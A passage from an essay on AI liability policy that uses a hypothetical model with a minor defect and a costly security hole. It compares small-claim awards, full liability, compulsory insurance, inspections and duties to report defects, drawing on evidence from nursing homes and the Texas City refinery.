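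The cars are evidence that manufacturers concentrate on what testers measure, though the passenger's side may have improved more slowly rather than worsened. Nursing homes provide stronger evidence that effort can shift. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, studied American nursing homes after they had to publish some measures of quality. Scores on the published measures improved, while scores on the others deteriorated. Lu found no sign that the homes had cut the resources devoted to quality, so they had probably moved effort from unpublished aspects of care to published ones.

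None of these studies involves a per-user penalty, and AI developers may care more about catastrophes than nursing homes do about unpublished scores. But Illinois employers responded to BIPA with consent forms for fingerprint scans, which fits the same pattern because plaintiffs could count missing forms.

### Four rules for one developer

A combination of rules could cover common small losses without drawing effort away from severe ones. Suppose the developer has $5 billion in assets and no insurance, preventing defect A costs only $5 million, and 10 percent of users file claims. The developer should now prevent both defects. The table adds three rules one at a time.

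| Rules in force | Expected payment for leaving A | Expected payment for leaving B | Developer prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability for harm | $1 million | $50 million | neither |
| The same, with $2 per claimant for small losses | $10 million | $50 million | A only |
| The same, with insurance that brings total cover to $20 billion | $10 million | $200 million | both |

The third row applies if insurers charge an accurate price. If the developer left B in place, it would pay $150 million a year for $15 billion of insurance. It would also still risk its own $5 billion, which adds an expected loss of $50 million a year.

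These rules also give the right result for the original version of A, which cost $20 million to prevent. The developer would save only $10 million by preventing it, so if its engineers had time to prevent only one defect, they would choose B. The fourth rule, a duty to report and withdraw faulty systems, limits the damage from defects that nobody prevented.

A legislature should adopt insurance and liability for serious harm before the $2 award. If it starts with the award and never adds insurance, the developer will prevent wordy answers and leave the security hole open.

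### Small sums and full liability

Administering the award for small losses would be expensive. If handling each claim costs 50 cents, 10 million claims would cost $5 million, a quarter of the $20 million the claimants receive. Polinsky and Shavell would add the state's cost of imposing a fine to the fine, because the violation causes that cost too. On that reasoning, the developer should pay $25 million in total.

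The award could also attract more claims than expected. If 30 percent of users rather than 10 percent claimed $2, the developer would owe $60 million, three times the harm. It would then spend $20 million to prevent the original defect A, which isn't worth preventing. A court could avoid this by fixing the total at $20 million and dividing it among everyone who claims. A civil penalty of 20 cents per exposed user would give the developer the same incentive without a claims process, but the users would get nothing.

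The developer should pay anything added to encourage lawsuits only once, as *Surprisingly Punitive Damages* proposes.

Full liability for serious harm requires courts to handle many individual claims. If each of the million theft victims had $1,000 in legal costs, the total would be $1 billion, or 5 percent of their losses. The bigger danger is that victims can't prove that the AI model let the thieves in. Even with full insurance, the developer has a reason to prevent B only if it expects to pay for at least half of the harm. If it had to pay for only 40 percent of the losses, its expected cost would be $80 million, and it would leave the hole open. Courts could increase damages to make up for the missing claims, although a single multiplier for all defendants can go wrong in the ways Craswell describes.

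### Insurance that responds to safety

Compulsory insurance has a cost even for a careful developer. If an insurer thinks that a 1 in 1,000 chance of the $20 billion loss remains after the security work, it will charge at least $15 million a year for the $15 billion of cover, plus its own expenses and profit. A young company with little revenue may be unable to afford that.

The insurance would also fail to improve safety if the insurer couldn't tell whether the developer had closed the security hole. The insurer would have to charge the same price either way, so the $100 million fix would save the developer only $50 million, the expected loss of its own assets, and the developer would not make it.

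Insurers could send inspectors, but inspections can mislead, as studies of nursing homes show. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* finds that homes respond strongly to an inspection and that nearly all of the changes disappear as soon as it is over. In *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, homes reduce their effort after an inspection and increase it as the next one approaches, and patients' survival follows the same cycle. The paper estimates that making the timing unpredictable would increase effort as much as adding 10 percent more inspections. An insurer that tests an AI model only on its release date, or once a year on a known day, would probably see it at its safest.

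If nobody will sell enough insurance, a regulator could penalize the developer for skipping the security work, as with the safety programs in Ramakrishnan's example. Skipping the work saves the developer $100 million and adds $50 million to its expected liability, for a net gain of $50 million. A penalty slightly above $50 million would change its decision if inspectors were sure to notice. If they noticed only half the time, the penalty would have to be slightly above $100 million. But the regulator has to know beforehand which work is necessary, and Polinsky and Shavell note that the expected harm from an act can be harder to calculate than the actual harm after an accident.

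### Reporting before the losses grow

As in the product recall test, the deadline for reporting and withdrawing a faulty model would depend on both reach and severity. If the thefts through the security hole were spread evenly over 100 days, each day's delay would cost $200 million, compared with $200,000 for wordy answers that waste users' time over the same period.

If the developer closes the security hole by withdrawing the model after ten days, the total loss is $2 billion instead of $20 billion. Early withdrawal reduces the harm and also makes liability work better, because a developer with $5 billion can pay for a $2 billion loss without insurance. At a 1 percent chance of B, the saving averages $180 million a year, enough to pay for a large team to monitor complaints and unusual transactions.

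Companies may respond to such a duty with paperwork. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that, before the Texas City explosion, workers had checked off critical startup steps without completing them, and someone had marked an outdated procedure as current. Regulators could instead ask for information that is harder to fake, such as records of near misses and of how long known security holes have stayed open. The board recommends a similar approach for refineries, where overdue equipment inspections can be a sign of danger before anyone gets hurt.

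Fear of punishment can also discourage incident reporting. The refinery's own safety plan for 2005 listed the risk that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences". Of eight earlier incidents involving the equipment that released the fuel in 2005, BP had investigated only two as safety incidents, and three did not appear in any company database. A developer that promptly reports a near miss should therefore face little or no penalty for it, unlike one that hides a dangerous defect.

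Reports will also help users discover that they have a claim. If the share who claim for wasted time rises from 10 to 30 percent, the right award falls from $2 to about 67 cents, unless the court has fixed the total. For serious losses, more claims help because they bring the developer's payments closer to the harm.

The duty helps least when a failure happens all at once. If criminals could empty a million accounts in one night, even a deadline of a few hours would come too late. The developer's reason to fix the vulnerability beforehand would have to come from liability and insurance, or from a penalty for releasing the model without doing the security work.
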